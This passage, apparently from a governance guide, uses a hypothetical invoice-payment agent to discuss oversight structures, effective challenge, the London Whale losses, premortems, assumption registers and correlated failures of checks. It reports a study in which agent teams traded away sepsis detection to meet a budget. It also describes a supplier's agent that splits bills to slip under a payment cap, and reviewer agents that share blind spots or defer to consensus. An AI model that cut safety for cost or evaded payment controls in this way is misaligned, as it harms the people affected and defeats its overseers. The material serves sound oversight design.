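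IMDA's illustration leaves a similar gap. Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agent, so they choose the tests that their own work must pass. The security team's red teaming does challenge the agent, but it mainly tests defences against attackers. A red team might never look for a fault that involves no attack, such as misreading a tax rule. The security team also helps to set the guardrails that it later tries to break, so it may miss the same weaknesses as their designers.

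IMDA offers the split only as an illustration and notes that every organisation is structured differently. Elsewhere it recommends regular audits of whether human oversight works, but does not assign them to a team. A company that copied the illustration exactly could have nobody whose job is to question the product team's evidence. It should add an independent validator for its riskier agents, and have someone who neither built the agent nor approves its actions audit the human oversight.

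### The dispute over separate teams

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue that separation is part of the problem and conclude that isolated compliance teams and one-off approvals suit agents badly. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed six German officials for about 30 minutes each in February and March 2025. Each official came from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal), and all had volunteered from a certificate course on AI that the interviewer coordinated.

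The officials said governance was well established only where the law required it. Separate units or individuals handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto projects. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as when starting a project or adding a new kind of data or a new feature, and oversight generally ended at approval. Officials often described the relationship as adversarial, and some said teams cut back their plans before showing them to the compliance units. Officials who had worked in mixed steering groups, which brought governance experts into project management, reported smoother governance and more successful projects.

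Schmitz and colleagues argue that the departments using agents must take on much of the oversight, because agents produce so many events that passing each one to a separate unit would cost too much. They accept that central specialist units may still be well suited to testing before launch and to occasional audits. They also warn that using agents may influence the judgment of the staff who now have to oversee them, so some central oversight will probably have to remain.

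The study usefully describes how approvals can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about agents. Six volunteers from one course cannot represent German government, let alone private companies. The researchers did not assess saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. They asked mostly about how agencies governed existing digital projects, then about what officials expected agents to change. The study did not compare agents under different oversight structures.

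Its argument about the number of events also needs a qualification, because the reviews that officials described followed changes to a project, not each action the software took. The invoice agent's 40,000 steps a day would therefore not trigger 40,000 reviews. Changes to the agent could still overwhelm a separate team. If the manufacturer made ten changes a month to the agent's instructions, tools or model, and each waited three weeks for a review, about seven reviews would be open at any time. The accounts team would soon be tempted to stop reporting changes that seemed small, including some that were significant.

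An official who cuts back a plan before the compliance unit reviews it might drop a useful feature to avoid an argument, and the public would lose out. The official might also drop an unnecessary request for personal data, which is the kind of change the review is meant to produce. The interviews do not show how often each happens.

Defenders of the three lines would keep the separation but change what each line does. Serine (2026) argues in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?* that the business team should define exactly where the agent stops and a person must decide. Risk and compliance teams should set the conditions for intervention, such as how much the agent's behaviour may drift before someone reviews it. Internal auditors should trace real cases from input to action, not just read minutes and approval records. At the manufacturer, they might pick 50 payments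 from the last quarter and check whether anyone could have stopped each one in time.

*Beyond the Black Box*, a paper by the consultancy IBM Promontory, which advises financial firms, describes these roles in more detail. Developers would test whether an agent respects its permissions when a tool refuses it access, and every agent would have a named owner. Risk teams would still validate agents before launch, but their main job would be to monitor them continuously for policy violations and unusual tool use. Auditors would check that the logs are complete and tamper-proof, and that an independent reviewer could reconstruct what the agent did.

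A risk team that monitors agents around the clock is running a control, so internal audit has to check the risk team's work as well as the engineers'. IBM Promontory also wants auditors to examine an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. IMDA cautions that this text may not faithfully explain what the agent did. An auditor should therefore rely mainly on the record of the agent's requests and the data it received, and treat the agent's stated reasoning as a lead to follow up.

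The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both want the people closest to the agent to oversee it day to day, and both keep some specialists separate. The IIA's 2020 text also says that all the lines work at the same time, so a compliance unit that approves a project once and then leaves is a poor example of the model. But such examples may be common. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which 60% said their organisations had not begun to coordinate their assurance work in this way or were only starting. Defenders of the model cannot blame every failure on poor implementation, because then no failure would count as evidence against it.

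One practical way to divide the work is by how quickly each review goes out of date. Gomez and colleagues judge that audits of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because models and attacks keep changing. Audits of access controls and logging last longer, and audits of who may decide or escalate last longest. These are judgments about AI developers, not measurements, but they probably apply to the manufacturer too. The accounts team and automated monitors should watch for odd payments, since an auditor who visits once a year would find them too late. The auditor is better placed to check whether engineers can secretly raise the payment limit, or whether alerts go to someone who has left the company.

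The manufacturer can divide its reviews of changes in a similar way. IMDA recommends defining which changes trigger a review and sorting them by the scrutiny they need. A reworded instruction might need only a standard set of automated tests that the validator had approved in advance, while the validator would personally review a new tool or a higher limit. If eight of the ten monthly changes needed only the automated tests, the validator would usually have one or two reviews open instead of seven.

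On this evidence, the case for an independent challenger is based more on reasoning about incentives and blind spots than on data. That case is strongest for agents that act alone and can cause serious losses. For an agent that only drafts meeting notes, a separate validator would probably cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

### Small firms and committees

A firm with 12 employees cannot fill seven separate roles, but the model allows people to combine first- and second-line duties. Mims notes that the 2026 version also covers outsourcing. If such a firm used an invoice agent, its only engineer could run it and the owner could approve its limits. An outside accountant could test a sample of payments each quarter and report to the owner. The vendor's test results would be useful but would not replace the accountant's, because the vendor wants to keep the customer.

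Gomez and colleagues compare three ways for AI developers to staff internal audit: with employees, with outsiders, or with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Outsiders raise fewer doubts about independence, but the company has to share more sensitive information with them. For the small firm, that means letting the accountant see suppliers' prices and bank details, which many firms' accountants see anyway. The owner remains the weak point because she approves the agent, benefits from the savings and receives the criticism, and no board oversees her. She could at least ask the accountant to send the findings to her co-owner or her bank, if she has either.

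Large organisations have the opposite problem. IBM Promontory reports that many institutions govern AI through committees drawn from risk, technology, legal, compliance and business teams, much like the steering groups the German officials praised. These committees can catch problems that cross departments. But a common criticism of the three lines, cited by Schuett, also applies to them: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The lawyer may approve the contract, the security specialist the login system and the engineer the test results, while each assumes somebody else has judged whether the agent should pay suppliers at all.

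A committee works better when it advises a named person who makes the decision. At the manufacturer, the committee could discuss the 10,000-euro limit and the four errors the validator found. The finance director would then decide, and the minutes would record her reasons and the name of anyone who disagreed.

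## What makes a challenge effective?

If the validator tests 300 larger invoices and finds four errors, the result protects the company only when the finance director can trust the test and acts on it. Effective challenge, which bank supervisors have asked for since 2011, is meant to ensure both.

### From incentives to independence

In its 2011 letter on model risk, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. According to the full guidance, people have more incentive to challenge a model when they are separate from its developers and when pay and culture reward criticism. Competence means technical knowledge and modelling skill. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and the backing of senior managers.

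The 2026 replacement, SR 26-2, keeps expertise and influence almost unchanged, but the Federal Reserve now asks for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" instead of incentives. The definition no longer covers pay and culture, although the text still mentions misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a conflict of interest. The older wording was more useful here, because a validator can work in a separate department and still lose part of a bonus if a launch is delayed.

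Under the new text, the quality of validation also depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the organisation arranges its risk function. This helps small firms, where the only available reviewer may be a capable colleague from another team. A separate department that only checks paperwork deserves no credit for being separate. But rigour is harder for an outsider to check than a reporting line, because it requires reading the review, so a company that wants to avoid criticism could declare its reviews rigorous and leave the developers in charge of them.

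In its version of the older guidance, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank supervisor, warned that a model's users can be unreliable challengers, because they look mainly at what affects their own results and are less likely to question an outcome that favours them. The manufacturer's accounts team, for example, has much less reason to complain if the agent sends it too few invoices to check than if it sends too many. The new text contains no similar warning.

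### Reviews that lack one condition

Suppose the validator is independent and well respected but knows little about AI agents. The engineers test the agent on 300 invoices that clerks have already paid, and it gets every one right. The validator confirms that the test took place and that the figures add up. But the agent can search the ledger, which still contains the clerks' payments, so it may have copied the answers. Someone who understood the agent's tools would have asked the engineers to hide those entries and repeat the test.

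Now suppose the reviewer is skilled and influential but helped to build the agent. She checks the invoices with the ledger entries hidden and finds four errors. All four invoices were poor scans, so she records the errors as scanning faults and reports that the agent made no mistakes. The poor scans did cause the errors, but suppliers will keep sending them. If the agent keeps getting four in 300 invoices wrong, the higher payment limit will cost about 1,400 euros a day in errors to save 200 euros of clerks' time.

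A junior analyst with the right skills and no stake in the project might report all four errors accurately and still change nothing if the finance director receives the memo after she has announced the new limit and her assistant files it. This is the easiest of the three failures for an auditor to find, since the memo exists and nobody answered it.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's 2012 losses are a well-documented test of these ideas. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. Other traders nicknamed the man behind the largest positions the London Whale. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, the office began using a new model to calculate value-at-risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 20. Banks set limits on this figure.

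The new model underestimated the risk, yet it passed the bank's internal review. According to CFO magazine's summary of the bank's task force report, the reviewers found that staff calculated the figure on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone". The bank approved the model anyway and never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation.

The reviewers had noticed a weak process but missed a specific mistake in it. The task force later found that one spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the correct calculation gives a change of about 3.9%, and the faulty one gives about 2%. The mistake halved the movements the model was supposed to measure. Recalculating a few rows by hand would have exposed it.

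In its own 2013 report, a US Senate subcommittee noted that the new model arrived while the office was breaching its risk limit. The model cut the office's reported risk by about half. Such a large drop, just when the office needed one, was a reason to examine the model more closely. But the people best placed to question the model were its users, who benefited from the lower figure.

Oversight of the traders also had problems. CFO reports that the office's risk committee met infrequently and that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices. Its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. JPMorgan Chase conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), slides for investors, that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity.

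Each condition failed somewhere, but in the review of the model the clearest failure was the reviewers' lack of influence. They had enough expertise to see that the spreadsheets were dangerous, and they wrote it down, but the bank still used the model and nothing forced anyone to fix the process afterwards. More rigour would also have helped, since nobody seems to have checked the formulas before approval.

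The bank's remedies covered all three conditions. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the US securities regulator, lists recommendations from a board review committee. The board was to tell managers what it expected of risk staff's "capabilities, stature, and independence". The board's risk committee would have to approve hiring or firing the chief risk officer, and would receive more systematic reports on model approvals and breaches of limits. Internal audit was to hire people with risk expertise and include the risk function in its audits.

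Much of this account comes from the bank itself. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, called the task force report an inside job and cited its statement that the task force's views on the chief executive matched the conclusions "he himself has reached". The board's committee, which had its own lawyers and an expert adviser, agreed with the substance of the report. The mechanical facts, such as the spreadsheet error, are probably reliable because they embarrass the bank, but the report's judgments about who was to blame deserve more caution.

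### Appointed critics and sincere ones

An organisation that lacks critics can appoint one, traditionally a devil's advocate who argues against a proposal whatever they privately believe. Psychologists have tested whether this works as well as having a member who really disagrees.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas from the people around them than devil's advocates did. One likely reason is that listeners discount an argument when they know the speaker was told to make it. A devil's advocate may also stop arguing once they have done what was asked of them.

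Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people generally made better decisions with a devil's advocate's critique than with an expert's recommendation alone. Because Schwenk's comparison was with having no critic, his result is compatible with Nemeth's finding that a sincere critic helps more than a devil's advocate.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) suggests that an appointed critic is useful when group members already disagree. The researchers asked people individually how they would divide money between two alternatives, then put them into groups of three that either agreed or disagreed at the outset. In some groups, one member had to play devil's advocate. Over several decisions, groups with both a devil's advocate and real disagreement became less likely to keep backing a losing choice. The role seems to have helped people voice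 doubts they already had rather than giving them new ones.

Dissent can also bring out facts. In a "hidden profile" experiment, each group member holds some information that the others lack, and the group can find the best option only by pooling it. According to *The dissemination of critical unshared information*, groups with a dissenting minority considered more of this unshared information, though their decisions improved less consistently. Groups whose members all began with different preferences considered more of it and made better decisions than groups with a lone dissenter.

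The experiments used small groups in short exercises, whereas a validator may spend weeks on one agent, so the findings are more relevant to the meeting where the finance director decides than to the testing beforehand. An appointed validator may become the person who always objects and whom everyone politely ignores. The best protection is to bring evidence, such as four wrong payments, because the errors are real whatever the validator privately thinks of the agent. The company could also ask the validator, the security team and an experienced clerk to write down their views separately before they meet, so that any disagreement is recorded before the most senior person speaks.

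If nobody disagrees, a serious effort to argue the opposing case may partly make up for it. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview about Nemeth's work, describes an investment firm that does this after choosing a stock to buy. Someone spends several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, then defends it under questioning. The interviewee calls this a "clone of authentic dissent".

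### Can another agent be the challenger?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of having one AI agent criticise another, and most did not work reliably. A company might hope that this approach would avoid these human difficulties, because agents don't have bonuses and can review every change overnight.

In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

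No program could meet both goals. The budget pays for treating 14 of the 100 patients, at most half of the 28 with sepsis. Catching 27 of the 28 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose what to sacrifice, and the researchers compared a single agent's choice with that of a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, about 30 times for each arrangement.

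Teams of agents were usually less safe than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a company can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability.

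The researchers then tried to close the gap with three kinds of review: by dedicated reviewers, by coders reviewing one another, and by the project manager. In each, a coder could not finish a piece of work until a reviewer approved it. The researchers then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six arrangements reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

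Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better on the sepsis task. Having the project manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work also worked better, though it helped less. The table shows average gains over an ordinary team across the five models. The sepsis score is the percentage of cases caught, and the recommender score is the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

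| Arrangement | Gain on sepsis (points) | Gain on recommender (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Lead and specification together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Individual results differed widely from the averages. On the sepsis task, a safety lead raised Mythos Preview's score by 79 points but did not improve the score of Opus 4.1, an older model. A higher score does not always mean a better program. A program that treated everybody would catch every case but spend four times the budget, so the researchers aimed for the single agent's balance rather than the highest possible safety score.

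Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the assembled program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases and tried to fix it. Teams did these three things less often than single agents did. Statistically, the behaviours account for 76% of the safety lead's benefit on the sepsis task but only 6% of the specification's. The specification probably worked by making each coder more cautious. These shares don't prove cause and effect, because the behaviours were observed rather than assigned. The link was also much weaker on the recommender task.

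The safety lead was one of the eight coders and could rewrite the others' work as well as criticise it, so it was more like an owner of the whole system's safety than an independent challenger in the bank supervisors' sense. The reviewers were closer to the usual idea of a challenger and could even withhold approval, but they helped less. A separate experiment on writing consulting proposals included a more independent ethics lead, who was outside the normal chain of command and had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, this lead alone raised the proposals' ethics scores above a single agent's, as judged by another Claude model.

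Adding a second agent to approve the first one's payments may achieve little for the manufacturer unless someone is also accountable for the result. An AI reviewer can usefully rerun invoices, search logs and draft objections. A person should still choose what it tests and sign the findings, partly because a reviewer built on the same model may make the same mistakes as the invoice agent. The study covers only Claude models building software and writing consulting proposals, so its figures may not hold for payments.

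### Rules for the invoice agent

The validator should be involved from when the accounts manager first proposes a higher limit, before anyone has promised the savings to the chief executive. The validator and the finance director can then agree what result would count as a failure. If they wait until the four errors are known, both will be tempted to set the standard just above or just below four. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete, in which case the bank should restrict its use or monitor it more closely. For the invoice agent, that could mean a limit of 6,000 euros for a month, with a clerk checking every payment above 5,000 the same day.

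Access matters as much as timing. The validator needs the agent's full logs, its instructions and a test copy of the agent that can process invoices without paying them. The validator must also be free to choose the invoices. Reading the engineers' summary is not enough, because it may leave out the problem. At JPMorgan the mistake was in a formula, and in the sepsis experiment the teams often failed to run the finished program at all.

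The validator has no veto, but a temporary hold would make objections harder to ignore. The payment tool would keep the old 5,000-euro limit until the finance director had answered every serious objection. JPMorgan, by contrast, used its model while the reviewers' concern about spreadsheets was still unresolved.

A simple log can record what happened to each objection. This one is invented.

| Objection | Finance director's answer | What changed |
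|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the clerks' payments during the test | Accepted | The engineers hid the entries and repeated the test, which found four errors in 300 |
| All four errors were on poor scans | Accepted | The payment tool sends poor scans above 5,000 euros to a clerk |
| The test included only six invoices in foreign currencies | Overruled, because such invoices are rare | Nothing; the risk committee has a copy, and the validator will look again in three months |

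The last column is the best guide to whether the challenge is working. Suppose a validator has reviewed 40 changes to the company's agents and none was altered as a result. If one change in ten had a serious fault, the chance that all 40 were sound would be about 1.5%, so either the engineers are unusually careful or the reviews are failing to get faults fixed. The number of objections would be a worse measure, because a validator can always increase it by objecting to minor things like formatting.

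The risk function could test whether challenge works by occasionally planting a fault, for instance by removing every foreign-currency invoice from a test set before the validator receives it. Validators should know in advance about this practice, and someone must make sure the planted fault never reaches the working agent. If the validator misses the fault, the company should find out whether the validator lacked skill, time or access. If the validator reports it and the launch goes ahead anyway, the problem lies with whoever received the report.

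## How are the assumptions behind an agent stress-tested?

The validator's test on 300 invoices shows how the agent handles those invoices, but the company's safety also depends on facts outside the agent. If a supplier's record contains a fraudster's account number, the agent can match every invoice to its order correctly and still pay the fraudster. Testing the agent would not reveal this problem, because the error is in the record. The finance director approved the agent partly because she believed the supplier records were accurate, so someone has to test that assumption too.

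A company lists the assumptions that must be true for the agent to be safe, then works out how each could prove false and what would happen if it did. The main method comes from military planning.

### Listing what must be true

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990, when the end of the Cold War made it risky to plan for a single future based on past trends. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set out its five steps in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, identify those that could fail, choose warning signs, act to keep the assumptions true, and prepare in case they fail anyway. An assumption is important if its failure would force significant changes to the organisation's plans. It is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. For the invoice agent,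 a sensible period is the six months until the finance director's acceptance lapses.

Official documents can leave out important assumptions, so reading them is not enough. When the RAND team studied a draft concept for future army operations, it found 23 assumptions, of which the documents stated 15. Among the examples the team published, only the unstated ones were arguably important, such as the belief that American long-range weapons would work. The invoice agent's approval papers would probably mention its 5,000-euro limit but not the assumption that clerks read what they approve. One way to find unstated assumptions is to ask of each control what would make it useless.

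Insiders are best at this part because they know how the work is done. Dewar and colleagues suggest that outsiders may be better at the next part, imagining what could make an assumption fail. They also advise planners to consider what could happen rather than try to predict what will.

An assumption register records the results. The company rates each assumption by how much depends on it and how good the evidence for it is. RAND's definition deliberately leaves out whether an assumption is true today, which suits an army looking 30 years ahead. A company can check many of its assumptions now, so it should also record the evidence and start with the assumptions that a lot depends on but little evidence supports.

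Each item also needs a warning sign, which RAND calls a signpost. It should be unambiguous and hard to fake. An email confirming a supplier's new bank details is a poor signpost because a fraudster could have sent it. Good signposts can appear well before the assumption fails. Dewar and colleagues describe how Royal Dutch/Shell considered building a multibillion-dollar gas platform that depended on gas prices holding up. Prices could fall if European countries dropped an informal agreement that limited Soviet suppliers to 35% of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners therefore identified people who might open up the Soviet economy, including Mikhail Gorbachev, whose rise would be an early warning.

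Finally, the company decides in advance what it will do when the sign appears. If it waits until then, people with invoices to pay will be tempted to explain the sign away. The register below, like the agent, is hypothetical.

| Assumption | How much depends on it | Evidence | Warning sign | Agreed response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier records are accurate | A lot | Fair: clerks phone suppliers about changes, but nobody has rechecked old records | A supplier has not received a payment that the ledger shows as sent | Hold payments to that supplier and recheck every record changed in the past year | Accounts manager |
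| Clerks read the invoices they approve | A lot | Weak: the system records only the approval | A clerk approves a deliberately faulty invoice | Give clerks fewer invoices a day, even if some payments are late | Accounts manager |
| The vendor announces model changes | A lot | Weak: the contract requires notice, but nobody has checked that the vendor gives it | The agent's results on 50 fixed invoices change overnight | Cut the payment limit to 500 euros until the validator has retested the agent | Head of engineering |
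| A clerk can cancel any payment before 5 p.m. | A lot | Good: engineers cancel a test payment every week | A test cancellation fails | Stop the agent's payments | Head of engineering |
| The agent cannot edit bank details | A lot | Good: the security team tries it every week | The log shows an edit under the agent's identity | Withdraw the agent's access and hold payments to the edited accounts | Head of security |
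| Invoices resemble those in the tests | Some | Fair: the tests included few foreign currencies | Foreign currencies exceed 5% of a week's invoices | Send all such invoices to clerks | Chief risk officer |
| The agent and its AI reviewer miss different faults | Some | None | Both miss more than five of 200 planted faults | Replace the reviewer with a check that uses other data | Head of engineering |

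Writing an assumption down precisely can expose a problem straight away. The accounts team might first have written that "every payment can be recalled", but a payment can be recalled only while it is in the queue. The fourth row therefore includes the 5 p.m. release, which shows that a mistake discovered in the evening may be permanent.

The manufacturer can act before a warning sign appears. It could negotiate a contract that makes the vendor pay for any unannounced model change. RAND would call this a shaping action because it makes the assumption more likely to hold. The manufacturer could also have clerks practise paying urgent bills without the agent, which is a hedging action because it helps only if an assumption fails.

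### The premortem

People may know about a weakness and keep quiet, especially once their managers have committed to a plan. Klein (2007) describes a remedy in *Performing a Project Premortem*. The leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then takes turns reading one aloud until the group has recorded them all. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The program's developers had already created a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

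The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the research, a 1989 study found that people listed about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. Klein cites the study as showing that people became 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons. The review also covers a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its disadvantages did. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it doesn't improve the plan itself.

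A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, also described in the review, is more encouraging. They gave teams of experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. An expert panel that did not know each team's method judged that premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. Premortem teams were also better at finding rare, serious problems that planners had missed in the real case behind the exercise.

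Teams can identify a risk and still not act on it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams through year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity was a common theme, yet few teams scaled back their designs. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reported a further drawback from four studies with 2,345 participants. People who imagined failing at tasks such as predicting sports results became less confident, but they tended to blame luck and other causes outside their control. They did no more than other participants to improve their results.

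Gandhi tested individuals, so groups may behave differently. Still, the accounts team could easily blame an imagined loss on "a clever fraudster" and overlook the supplier records that nobody has rechecked. The manufacturer could ask everyone to write at least one cause that the company controls. Each plausible cause should go into the register with a response and an owner. The game developers thought of responses too, but few simplified their plans, so the owner also needs a deadline to make the change or explain why it isn't needed.

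### When two checks are worth only one

The last row of the register affects how much protection the company gets from several checks. A second AI agent reviews every match the invoice agent makes between an invoice and an order. In tests, each agent misses 10% of faulty invoices. If 40 faulty invoices arrive each working day, the company receives 10,000 in a year of 250 working days.

If the two fail independently, the reviewer catches 90% of the faults that get past the invoice agent. Only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, get through, which is 100 a year. But if they have exactly the same blind spots, the reviewer catches none of the faults that the agent missed, and 1,000 get through. The general rule is:

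share that gets through = share the agent misses × share of those that the reviewer also misses

Testing each check separately does not detect correlated failure, in which checks or agents fail together because they share a model, data or design. Both checks show a 10% failure rate whether together they let through 100 bad payments a year or 1,000.

Most real cases probably lie between the extremes. In the third column of the table, every check misses the same 5% of all faults, and each independently misses enough of the others to bring its total to 10%.

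| Number of checks | Fully independent | Partly shared blind spots | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

With partly shared blind spots, the third check achieves almost nothing, and a hundred more would still let 5% of faults through.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for large groups of agents that share a model. The risk from common shocks, such as a bad update or a new attack, doesn't disappear however many agents there are. They illustrate this by simulating how much money a firm would need per agent to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. The firm would need $2,245 for a single agent. With 256 independent agents, losses average out and the amount falls to $153 per agent. If the 256 agents share one model, it falls only to $782.

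Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that a firm should get no credit for diversification among agents on one base model. Their proof shows what follows if a common shock exists, but nobody has measured how large that shock is for real agents, and they chose the simulation's figures for illustration. Even in the simulation, the amount per agent was about 65% lower for agents sharing a model than for a single agent. Giving no credit is thus a cautious rule for firms that cannot measure the overlap, rather than an estimate of it.

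Reid and colleagues' review of research on how agents fail together cites a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This suggests that a reviewer from a different vendor is less independent than a company might expect. But some agreement would happen by chance, since two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The 60% also cannot be used in the formula above, because it covers only cases where both models are wrong, while the formula requires the rate at which the reviewer is wrong when the agent is.

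Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Barrak of agents that work in sequence, one planning, one carrying out the plan and one criticising the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Agents also tend to defer to an apparent consensus, so a reviewer that sees the invoice agent's verdict may go along with it. Reid and colleagues recommend using varied models and prompts and initially hiding agents' answers from one another. Their framework is an argument based on such studies and talks with companies, and they do not test whether organisations that follow it have fewer failures.

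The manufacturer can measure how often its own checks miss the same faults. The validator could plant 200 faulty invoices in a test system and record which ones each check misses. If two checks each miss 20 and are independent, they should miss about two of the same invoices. If they miss nine of the same invoices, 4.5% of the faults get through instead of 1%. The count is small, so the true rate could be well above or below 4.5%, but nine shared misses would be unlikely if the checks were independent.

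Different information usually helps more than a different model when testing an agent's assumptions. Two models that read the same forged invoice may both treat it as genuine. A warehouse record of what arrived comes from someone who saw the goods, and a forger outside the company cannot easily change it.

### Scenario exercises

A register lists assumptions one at a time, but a single incident can break several at once. In a scenario exercise, the people who would respond to a real incident work through an invented one, either in discussion or on a test copy of the system.

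A natural first scenario is an attacker who takes over a real supplier's mailbox. The attacker knows the order numbers and writes in the supplier's usual style, then asks for payments to go to a new account. The agent may correctly pass the request to a clerk. The exercise mainly tests whether the clerk phones the number on file or the one in the email, and whether anyone checks that supplier's other recent invoices.

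To rehearse an unannounced model update, the engineers could switch the test copy to a different model version without telling the accounts team and measure how long it takes anyone to notice. Nagaraj and Lee treat any change of the base model as a reason to validate an agent again, but the company has to detect the change first. If the company runs the 50 fixed invoices only at 8 a.m. and the vendor changes the model at 9, the agent could make most of a day's 1,900 payments before the next run.

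A vendor outage causes a surge in volume the next day. If the model is unavailable for a day, five clerks working eight hours at ten minutes per invoice can process 240 of the 2,000 that arrive. The other 1,760 join the next day's 2,000. If the agent pays 95% of the combined total at an average of 800 euros, it will need to pay out about 2.9 million euros, far above the daily cap of 1.8 million. Suppliers will complain, and someone will suggest lifting the cap for a day. It is better to decide in advance who may lift it, by how much, and which invoices to pay first. Otherwise the company could remove its main protection against large losses on the day when a fraudulent invoice would be easiest to miss.

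The hardest scenario to set up involves an agent that the company doesn't control. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open settings with no common authority. They warn that a company can misclassify its own system by assuming that its suppliers and customers are people. The invoice agent appears to belong to the first kind until a supplier assigns its own agent to get bills paid quickly. That agent might discover that a 12,000-euro bill waits for a clerk while three 4,000-euro bills go through immediately. It could then start splitting bills without anyone at the supplier intending fraud. In the exercise, one team could play the supplier's agent and look for such tactics, while the other checks whether the 10,000-euro daily cap per supplier stops them.

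Reid and colleagues found that companies still rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, so there is little experience to draw on. In Nagaraj and Lee's theory, agents on different models can still fail together if they rely on one another more heavily under stress, so varying the models may not be enough.

Exercises should also combine moderate problems, because a busy month-end with two clerks on holiday and a new type of forged invoice is more likely than a single major disaster. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, some single changes, such as doubling how often attacks occurred, pushed losses past some of the firm's limits. A moderate increase in every pressure at once pushed them past all the limits, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3, though the exact factors mean little because the inputs were invented.

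### Problems that nobody listed

People cannot list what they have not imagined. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners can never know whether their list of assumptions is complete, but expect repeated rounds to improve it. They also accept that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test, because planners can find an exercise useful and still miss an assumption that later fails.

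The best response is to have some protections that do not depend on the list. The daily cap of 1.8 million euros limits the loss from a forged invoice, a faulty update or a cause that nobody has thought of. Staged exposure works similarly. The agent could start with 100 invoices a day and a cap of 100,000 euros, then take on more after a month without serious problems. An unforeseen fault in the first month would cost at most 100,000 euros a day, and the company would learn about it while clerks were still handling the other 1,900 invoices.

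These protections have gaps. A month at low volume will not reveal a fault that appears only at year-end or under heavy load, and a patient fraudster may wait for the higher cap. A payment cap also doesn't stop the agent from leaking suppliers' prices. The cap works only if all the agent's payments go through the tool that enforces it and the tool adds them up correctly. The company can check both conditions by searching for any other route to the bank and by trying to send one euro more than the cap from a test account.

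## What can testing show before an agent gets real authority?

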